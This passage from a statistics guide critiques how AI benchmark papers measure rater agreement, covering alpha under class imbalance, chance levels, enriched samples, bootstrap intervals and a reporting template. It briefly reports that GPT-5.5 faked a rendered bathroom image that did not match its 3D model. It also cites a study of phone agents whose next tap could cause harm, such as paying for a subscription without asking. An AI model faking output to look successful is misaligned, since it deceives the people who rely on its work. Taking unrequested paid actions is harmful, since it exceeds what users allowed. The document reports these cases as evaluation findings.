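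Agreement may now be lower, as Mazeika and colleagues predicted it would be once the agents' work became more complex. In 2025, raters took only 11 minutes on average to reach a verdict, partly because many mistakes were obvious. Newer mistakes can be harder to see. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and raters had to open the 3D model to find that the picture didn't match it.

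The Center for AI Safety also found that an automated judge became less accurate on newer models' work. Its developers had adjusted the judge to match the 3.3% success rate that human raters gave older models, but it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human raters accepted 6.3%. A check on older work may therefore not hold for newer work, though these figures don't show that people now disagree more with each other.

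Raters could disagree somewhat more often without making the labels unreliable. At a base rate of 41.3%, alpha stays above 0.800 if raw agreement is above about 90%, and above 0.667 if raw agreement is above 84%. The original target of 85% agreement would now give an alpha of about 0.69.

### When "chance" assumes equal use of every answer

To compare agents that mostly failed, Mazeika and colleagues also showed raters two agents' work on the same project and let them prefer either one or call it a tie. The raters agreed 56.9% of the time. The paper describes this as far above the 33% expected by chance, but chance agreement is 33% only if raters use all three answers equally often.

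The researchers randomised the order of the two agents, so "first" and "second" should be about equally common. If t is the share of ties, expected agreement is

E = t² + (1 − t)²/2

This is lowest, at one third, when t is one third. The paper doesn't give t, but reports that raters preferred opposite agents 5.9% of the time. If that is also a share of rater pairs, the remaining 37.2% of pairs combined a tie with a preference. Ties then make up 18.6% of the ratings plus the share of pairs in which both raters chose a tie.

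| Pairs in which both chose a tie | Ties among all ratings | Expected agreement | Chance-corrected score | Agreement when both had a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.32 | 91% |
| 20% | 39% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 86% |
| 40% | 59% | 0.43 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 50% | 69% | 0.52 | 0.10 | 54% |

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that raters are "directionally nearly always in agreement". That is reasonable if ties were fairly uncommon. In the last row, however, two raters who both had a preference would have chosen the same agent little more often than chance. Publishing the share of ties would show whether the conclusion is justified.

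### Thirteen human-like behaviours

A paper that attributes a low alpha to class imbalance needs to show that the same raw agreement would give a good alpha if the labels were evenly split. For yes/no labels, that alpha is about equal to PABAK (2A − 1, where A is raw agreement), so it reaches 0.667 only if raw agreement is at least 83%.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measures how often chatbots behave as if they were human, for example by claiming to have a childhood. Language models did most of the labelling. To check their labels, the researchers asked people whether each of 13 behaviours was present in a sample of 924 chatbot replies. Three raters from a pool of 37 judged each reply.

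The test can be run on the published figures because raw agreement and alpha are both computed from the same yes/no labels. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Behaviour | Raw agreement | Alpha | Share of rarer label | Alpha if evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reference to a relationship with the user | 95.6% | 0.101 | 3% | 0.91 |
| Personal relationships | 91.8% | 0.488 | 9% | 0.84 |
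| Personal history | 87.5% | 0.616 | 21% | 0.75 |
| Physical embodiment | 85.2% | 0.415 | 15% | 0.70 |
| Physical movement | 84.4% | 0.545 | 22% | 0.69 |
| Sensory input | 79.3% | 0.353 | 20% | 0.59 |
| Desires | 76.8% | 0.233 | 19% | 0.54 |
| Agency | 71.7% | 0.249 | 25% | 0.43 |
| Emotions | 71.3% | 0.307 | 29% | 0.43 |
| Validation | 69.9% | 0.265 | 29% | 0.40 |
| Sentience | 68.9% | 0.274 | 31% | 0.38 |
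| Relatability | 61.4% | 0.201 | 41% | 0.23 |
| Empathy | 55.6% | 0.111 | 49% | 0.11 |

Imbalance can explain why the first five behaviours have an alpha below 0.667, but not the other eight, whose alphas would still be below 0.60 with evenly split labels. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that yes/no labels lower alpha because every disagreement is a complete mismatch, but this makes no difference because expected disagreement also consists of complete mismatches. They describe the alphas as poor to moderate, but the highest is 0.616 and their moderate range starts at 0.67.

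Alpha is almost the same for empathy and for explicit references to a relationship, but for different reasons. The empathy labels were split almost evenly, so chance would have given 50% agreement, and the raters agreed on only 56% of pairs. Relationship references were so rare that a few disagreements brought alpha close to zero.

Imbalance doesn't make the "yes" labels trustworthy, even for relationship references. Positive agreement was about 0.12, so when one rater saw a reference, another saw it only about one time in eight. The figures imply about 70 "yes" ratings, and only three to nine of the 924 replies could have had a "yes" majority. The researchers included extra examples of rare behaviours, but still had too few of this one to test the language models properly. The models' combined labels had a weighted precision of 1.00 against the human majority, but if the weights are each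 label's share of the replies, a system that always answered "no" would have scored at least 0.98.

The low agreement on empathy matters more for the paper's conclusions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that relationship-building behaviours, such as empathy and validation, were the most frequent kind in all four chatbots tested. They also report that language models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, or more often, but this is a low standard for empathy because people's agreement with each other on it was low.

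An experiment with 1,101 people separately supports the benchmark. On average, participants rated a chatbot instructed to show the behaviours 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.25 for one instructed to avoid them. This suggests that the behaviours together affect how human-like a chatbot seems, but it doesn't show that the labels for any single behaviour are reliable.

### A five-point scale where most scores are neutral

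In *PIVOTS-Bench*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) scored relationships between people in videos from −2 to +2 on six dimensions. They blamed imbalance for the low alpha on one dimension, power, which records who dominates. Its alpha was 0.64, with 86% exact agreement.

The check is harder here because the published alpha is ordinal. The earlier calculation, which gave an expected agreement of 0.61 for power, assumed a nominal alpha. The same formula gives −0.03 for involvement (how close the relationship is), which is impossible because expected agreement can't be negative.

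The paper also lists how often each final score occurs, which allows a rough estimate of nominal alpha. On the power dimension, 544 of the 765 scores were neutral. If the individual raters used the scores in about the same proportions, and exact agreement is the share of rater pairs that matched, expected agreement was about 0.54 and nominal alpha about 0.70. The same method gives an alpha of 0.71 for valence (how pleasant the interaction is). With the mix of scores found for valence, the raw agreement on power would have given an alpha of about 0.78, so imbalance lowers nominal alpha for power by only about 0.08.

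For power, the published ordinal alpha is lower than the estimated nominal alpha. On the other five dimensions it is higher, as expected when most disagreements are between neighbouring scores. If every disagreement about power had been between neutral and a neighbouring score, ordinal alpha would have been about 0.77 despite the imbalance. The published 0.64 suggests that raters sometimes disagreed about which person was dominant. They may have confused the direction of the relationship, since each score describes how one person sees the other. Testing this would require a nominal alpha or a table of which scores raters gave to the same item.

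Imbalance also affects how to read the models' results. Zhang and colleagues give 20% as the chance level for each dimension, which again assumes that every score is equally common. A system that always answered "neutral" would get 71% on power. GPT-5, the best of the five models in the main comparison, got about 67% across the two sets of videos.

The way the researchers produced the scores may be a bigger problem than imbalance. GPT-5 scored every relationship first, and team members then revised about a quarter of its scores. If the raters whose agreement was measured all started from GPT-5's scores, they would have agreed wherever they left those scores unchanged, which would raise both raw agreement and alpha. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's scores may have influenced the raters, which may have inflated the model's results on the benchmark.

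### Questions to ask about a benchmark paper

- Is "agreement" the share of rater pairs that matched, the share of unanimous items, or the share of ratings that matched the majority?
- How often did raters use each label, before anyone audited or combined their ratings?
- Does the quoted chance level assume that raters used every answer equally often?
- If the paper blames imbalance for a low alpha, would the same raw agreement give a good alpha with evenly split labels?
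- How often did raters agree on the rare label?
- Do raw agreement and alpha treat near misses in the same way?
- Did the raters work independently, or did they start from the same model's answers?
- Has anyone measured agreement on work as good as the systems now produce?
- What would a system score if it always gave the most common answer?

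## Sampling, uncertainty and what to report

Most projects check agreement on only part of a benchmark, so the agreement score depends on which items they pick. When one label is rare, the score also depends on a handful of ratings. Readers can allow for both problems if a paper reports how the items were chosen, an interval around alpha and the number of rare cases.

### Choosing items for the agreement check

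A random sample has roughly the same mix of labels as the benchmark, but it may contain very few rare cases, so some researchers enrich the sample with extra ones.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots' answers respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two researchers divided 4,496 answers between them and labelled each as aligned, partially aligned, misaligned or not applicable. To check agreement, each relabelled 135 answers that the other had labelled. They made sure that at least a third of these 270 answers were misaligned, compared with 25% in the whole benchmark, and that the sample covered all 30 articles and all four chatbots.

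The two researchers gave the same label to 81.9% of the answers, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.801. Enriching the sample gave them at least 90 misaligned answers to compare instead of about 67, which better tests whether they share a standard for misalignment. But the 0.801 describes the enriched sample. With the same amount of disagreement and the benchmark's real mix of labels, kappa would be about 0.78. The amount of disagreement could change too, since the researchers often found it hardest to tell partially aligned answers from misaligned ones. Calculating kappa for the benchmark's real mix would require separate results for each label, and the agreement table gives only overall results.

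The sample covers every article, but about nine answers per article are too few to show that the labels are reliable for each one or to support the paper's comparison of misalignment rates between articles.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separated two kinds of item. They tested AI agents that operate a phone, at moments when the next tap could cause harm, such as by paying for a subscription without asking. Two experts labelled each action as safe, unsafe or not useful, without knowing which model had acted or which label the other expert had chosen.

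| Sample | Actions | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.91 |

The first row estimates agreement on ordinary actions. Its two scores imply an expected agreement of 0.37, and the average mix of outcomes in the published results for the eight agents gives 0.36, so the sample looks representative. The second row estimates agreement on hard cases. Its interval is wide enough to include a much lower kappa, so it doesn't establish that the experts agreed just as well on these cases.

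### Reweighting an enriched sample

An enriched sample can still give an estimate for the whole benchmark if the researchers recorded how they selected it. Suppose one rater labels all 2,000 replies in a benchmark and marks 100 as unsafe. A second rater then checks 50 of the unsafe replies and 50 of the safe ones. Each checked unsafe reply represents two replies in the benchmark (100/50), and each checked safe reply represents 38 (1,900/50). Multiplying the counts by these weights restores the benchmark's proportions of replies that the first rater marked safe and unsafe.

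| | In the sample | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 30 | 60 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 20 | 40 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 3 | 114 |
| Both say safe | 47 | 1,786 |
| Raw agreement | 77% | 92% |
| Alpha | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Positive agreement | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The weights have to come from the label used to select the items, which here is the first rater's. Using the majority label or the second rater's label would give the wrong mix of items.

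Reweighting also shows that the estimate depends heavily on a few replies. The three replies that the first rater passed and the second marked unsafe now count as 114. Alpha would be 0.48 with two such replies and 0.33 with four. An enriched sample therefore still needs plenty of items with the common label, because the cases a rater missed are among them.

### How one rating can move alpha

In table C, two raters disagreed on 10 of 100 items and never agreed on a "yes". Changing one of those disagreements to an agreed "yes" raises alpha from −0.05 to 0.14. The same change in table A, where half the labels are "yes", raises alpha only from 0.80 to 0.82.

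Published scores can be just as fragile. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* had six language models judge about 300 English replies to requests for things like financial advice. The judges agreed 99.8% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but alpha was only 0.40, which the study calls moderate. A single reply could produce that alpha, if three of the six judges called it a refusal and all six answered "no" for every other reply. If a fourth judge also called it a refusal, alpha would be 0.60, the value the study reports for the Arabic versions.

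### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval estimates how much alpha would vary if the same raters labelled different samples of items. The method uses the existing items to represent all the items that could have been chosen.

1. Put the ratings in a table with one row per item.
2. Draw rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new table has as many rows as the original. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
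3. Calculate alpha for the new table, including its expected disagreement.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.
5. Sort the results and drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

For an enriched sample, the draws should be made separately within each part of the sample, and each new table reweighted.

These are the intervals for the three tables with 90% raw agreement:

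| Table | Share of "yes" | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.90 |
| B | 10% | 0.45 | About 0.1 to 0.7 |
| C | 5% | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 |

Table B's interval runs from almost no agreement beyond chance to above the 0.667 threshold. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.35–0.54.

The bootstrap interval for table C is far too narrow. The original table has no items that the raters agreed were "yes", so the resampled tables can't have any either. But finding none in 100 items is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and replacing three agreed "no" items with three agreed "yes" items would have given an alpha of 0.32. When raters never agree on the rare label, a paper should report this and not rely on the bootstrap.

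### Why to resample whole items

Alpha compares ratings of the same item, so resampling has to keep each item's ratings together. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), which treats repeated runs of a prompt as raters, resamples single ratings instead. An item with two ratings may then lose one and drop out of the calculation. Another item may gain a copy of one of its ratings, and the copy would count as agreement with the original if the software treated them as separate ratings.

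Sometimes the resampling unit should be larger than an item. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, resamples whole sections for its agreement scores because it selected sections, not single responses, for the agreement check. Tang and colleagues resample by case, which keeps together the actions that different agents took at the same moment.

Software may also use the customary bootstrap for alpha, which recalculates observed disagreement for each resampled table but leaves expected disagreement fixed (Hughes, 2022, *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*). In Hughes's simulations, this shortcut produced intervals that were much too narrow in small samples. Recalculating both observed and expected disagreement helped, but the intervals were still too narrow because small resampled tables contain so many duplicate rows.

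Hughes recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time, together with a slightly different estimate of alpha. For one of Krippendorff's examples, which has 12 items, the customary interval is 0.46 to 1.00 and the jackknife interval is 0.23 to 0.95. With 365 items, the two methods gave almost the same result. Hughes used continuous scores for 4 to 16 items to measure how often the intervals contained the true value, so his results may not apply to a rare yes/no label. In table B, for example, the shortcut barely changes the interval.

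### Why three to five raters are too few to resample

Resampling items shows what might happen if the same raters labelled other items, but not what other raters would do. To support a claim about raters in general, a study has to resample the raters too, keeping each drawn rater's ratings together across all items.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show that ignoring that the same people rate many items can make a difference between models look more significant than it is. They used real human ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other. With 5,000 ratings of chatbot conversations, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each item and 0.045 when they drew one set of raters for all items. On a dataset of social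 media comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These tests don't measure alpha, but an interval for alpha that ignores differences between raters will be too narrow for the same reason.

This kind of resampling doesn't work with a small team, because it often picks the same person more than once. With three raters, two-thirds of the resamples contain only one pair of different people, and one-ninth contain none because they pick the same person all three times.

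Resampling only the raters in the five-rater example, and counting each person once per draw, gives an interval for alpha of 0.17 to 1.00. The low end comes from draws with one lenient and one strict rater, and the high end from draws in which all the raters share a standard. Even this interval may be misleading, because resampling can't introduce a third standard that nobody on the team holds.

Pandita and colleagues note that projects typically collect three to five ratings per item and often don't keep the rater identifiers needed for this analysis. They recommend using more raters. For the chatbot conversations, the designs that reached significance with the fewest total ratings used 40 to 100 ratings per item. A project with only three to five raters should limit its claims to those raters and report the agreement between each pair.

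### Planning for enough rare cases

Table B has 100 items, but its alpha depends mostly on the 15 that at least one rater marked "yes". Researchers should therefore plan their sample size around the number of such items. With two raters, a positive agreement of about 0.50 has a margin of error of roughly 1 divided by the square root of that number. The margin is about 0.10 either way with 100 such items and 0.20 with 25.

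At that level of agreement, the share of items with at least one "yes" is one and a half times the base rate. A random sample would therefore need these sizes:

| Base rate of "yes" | Items needed for about 100 rare cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 670 |
| 5% | 1,330 |
| 1% | 6,670 |

Estimating alpha takes about the same number, because alpha is close to positive agreement when one label is rare. Enrichment can reduce the work, but the items with the common label then have large weights, so the margin will be wider than you would expect from the number of rare cases.

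### A reporting template

This table gives the results a paper should report, filled in for the five-rater example.

| What to report | Five-rater example |
|---|---|
| Items checked, and how they were chosen | All 100 responses in the benchmark |
| Raters, and who rated what | Five raters, each labelling every response independently |
| Share of "unsafe" labels, by rater | 4%, 4%, 4%, 24%, 24% |
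| Rare cases | 24 responses with at least one "unsafe" vote |
| Spread of votes | No "unsafe" votes on 76 responses, two on 20, five on four |
| Raw agreement, as a share of rater pairs | 88% |
| Nominal alpha, with 95% interval | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.61), resampling responses only |
| Positive and negative agreement | 0.50 and 0.93 |
| Agreement within and between groups | 100% within each group, 80% between them |
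| How the groups were found | From the agreement matrix, not yet tested on other responses |
| How the final labels were made | Majority vote, which marks four responses unsafe |
| Results under each group's labels | 96% safe by the lenient standard, 76% by the strict one |

The interval for alpha lies entirely below 0.667, so a different sample of similar responses would probably not have reached that threshold. The interval does not account for how alpha might change with a different team of raters.

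A paper with room for only one sentence on agreement should give raw agreement, the number of ratings for each label and the number of raters. For a yes/no label, readers can use these figures to calculate alpha, AC1, and positive and negative agreement, at least approximately. They can't calculate an interval or detect rater groups from these figures alone, so researchers should also publish the individual ratings, with an anonymous identifier for each rater.

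### How the template compares with current advice and practice

James recommends reporting much of the same information, including confidence intervals, the rater design, missing data, how common each label is, and how labels vary within items and between subgroups. He prefers intervals to p-values because a p-value can show that agreement is better than chance but not how precise the estimate is. He also asks for raters' training and backgrounds, their pay and time limits, and examples of ambiguous items. These details are worth adding because they can help explain differences between raters that the template only records.

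The template adds positive agreement and results under each group's labels. It gives no reason to choose alpha to get around class imbalance. James compares measures and rates alpha as moderately sensitive to imbalance and Fleiss' kappa as highly sensitive, but the two are almost identical for yes/no labels with no missing ratings.

The study of safety judges reports alpha, Cohen's kappa for pairs of judges, and exact agreement, because each can be hard to interpret when one label dominates. Reporting all three is better than reporting only one, but it can still hide a split among the judges. The judges agreed 74% of the time on whether the English replies to advice requests were safe, but alpha was −0.04. The study attributes this pattern to label imbalance. If the 74% is the share of judge pairs that matched, the rarer label made up about 15% of the ratings.

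Much of that 15% probably came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which, unlike the other judges, called most of these replies unsafe. A judge that called every reply unsafe would by itself make 17% of all ratings unsafe, so this judge's strictness probably explains much of the low alpha. Pairwise kappa doesn't make this obvious, because it is zero whenever one judge in a pair gives every reply the same label. The study's chart of how often each judge called a reply safe shows it, which is why the template includes base rates by rater.

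*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether differences between raters affect a result. Sixteen volunteers scored how thoroughly reports on AI models covered seven topics, such as bias and environmental costs, from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (a detailed one). Two people independently scored 390 of the items. They gave the same score 85.4% of the time and scores within one point 96.2% of the time. Ordinal alpha was 0.75 for reports published with a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. The paper gives no intervals for these alphas. An interval for the 0.75 should be computed by resampling whole models, because the 140 items behind it come from only 20 models, each scored on all seven topics.

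Reuel and colleagues' main finding was that developers' own reports had less detail than those by third parties. To test this, they refitted their statistical model with a term for each rater's severity on each topic. Developers' reports still scored lower on all seven topics, with at least 98% probability on each. When they also allowed for differences between items, those differences were much larger on five topics than the differences in rater severity.

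This approach suits a project with many raters whose severity varies by degree. It is less suitable for five raters with two distinct standards, because five people are too few to estimate how severity varies. In that case, it is simpler to recalculate the results separately with each group's labels.
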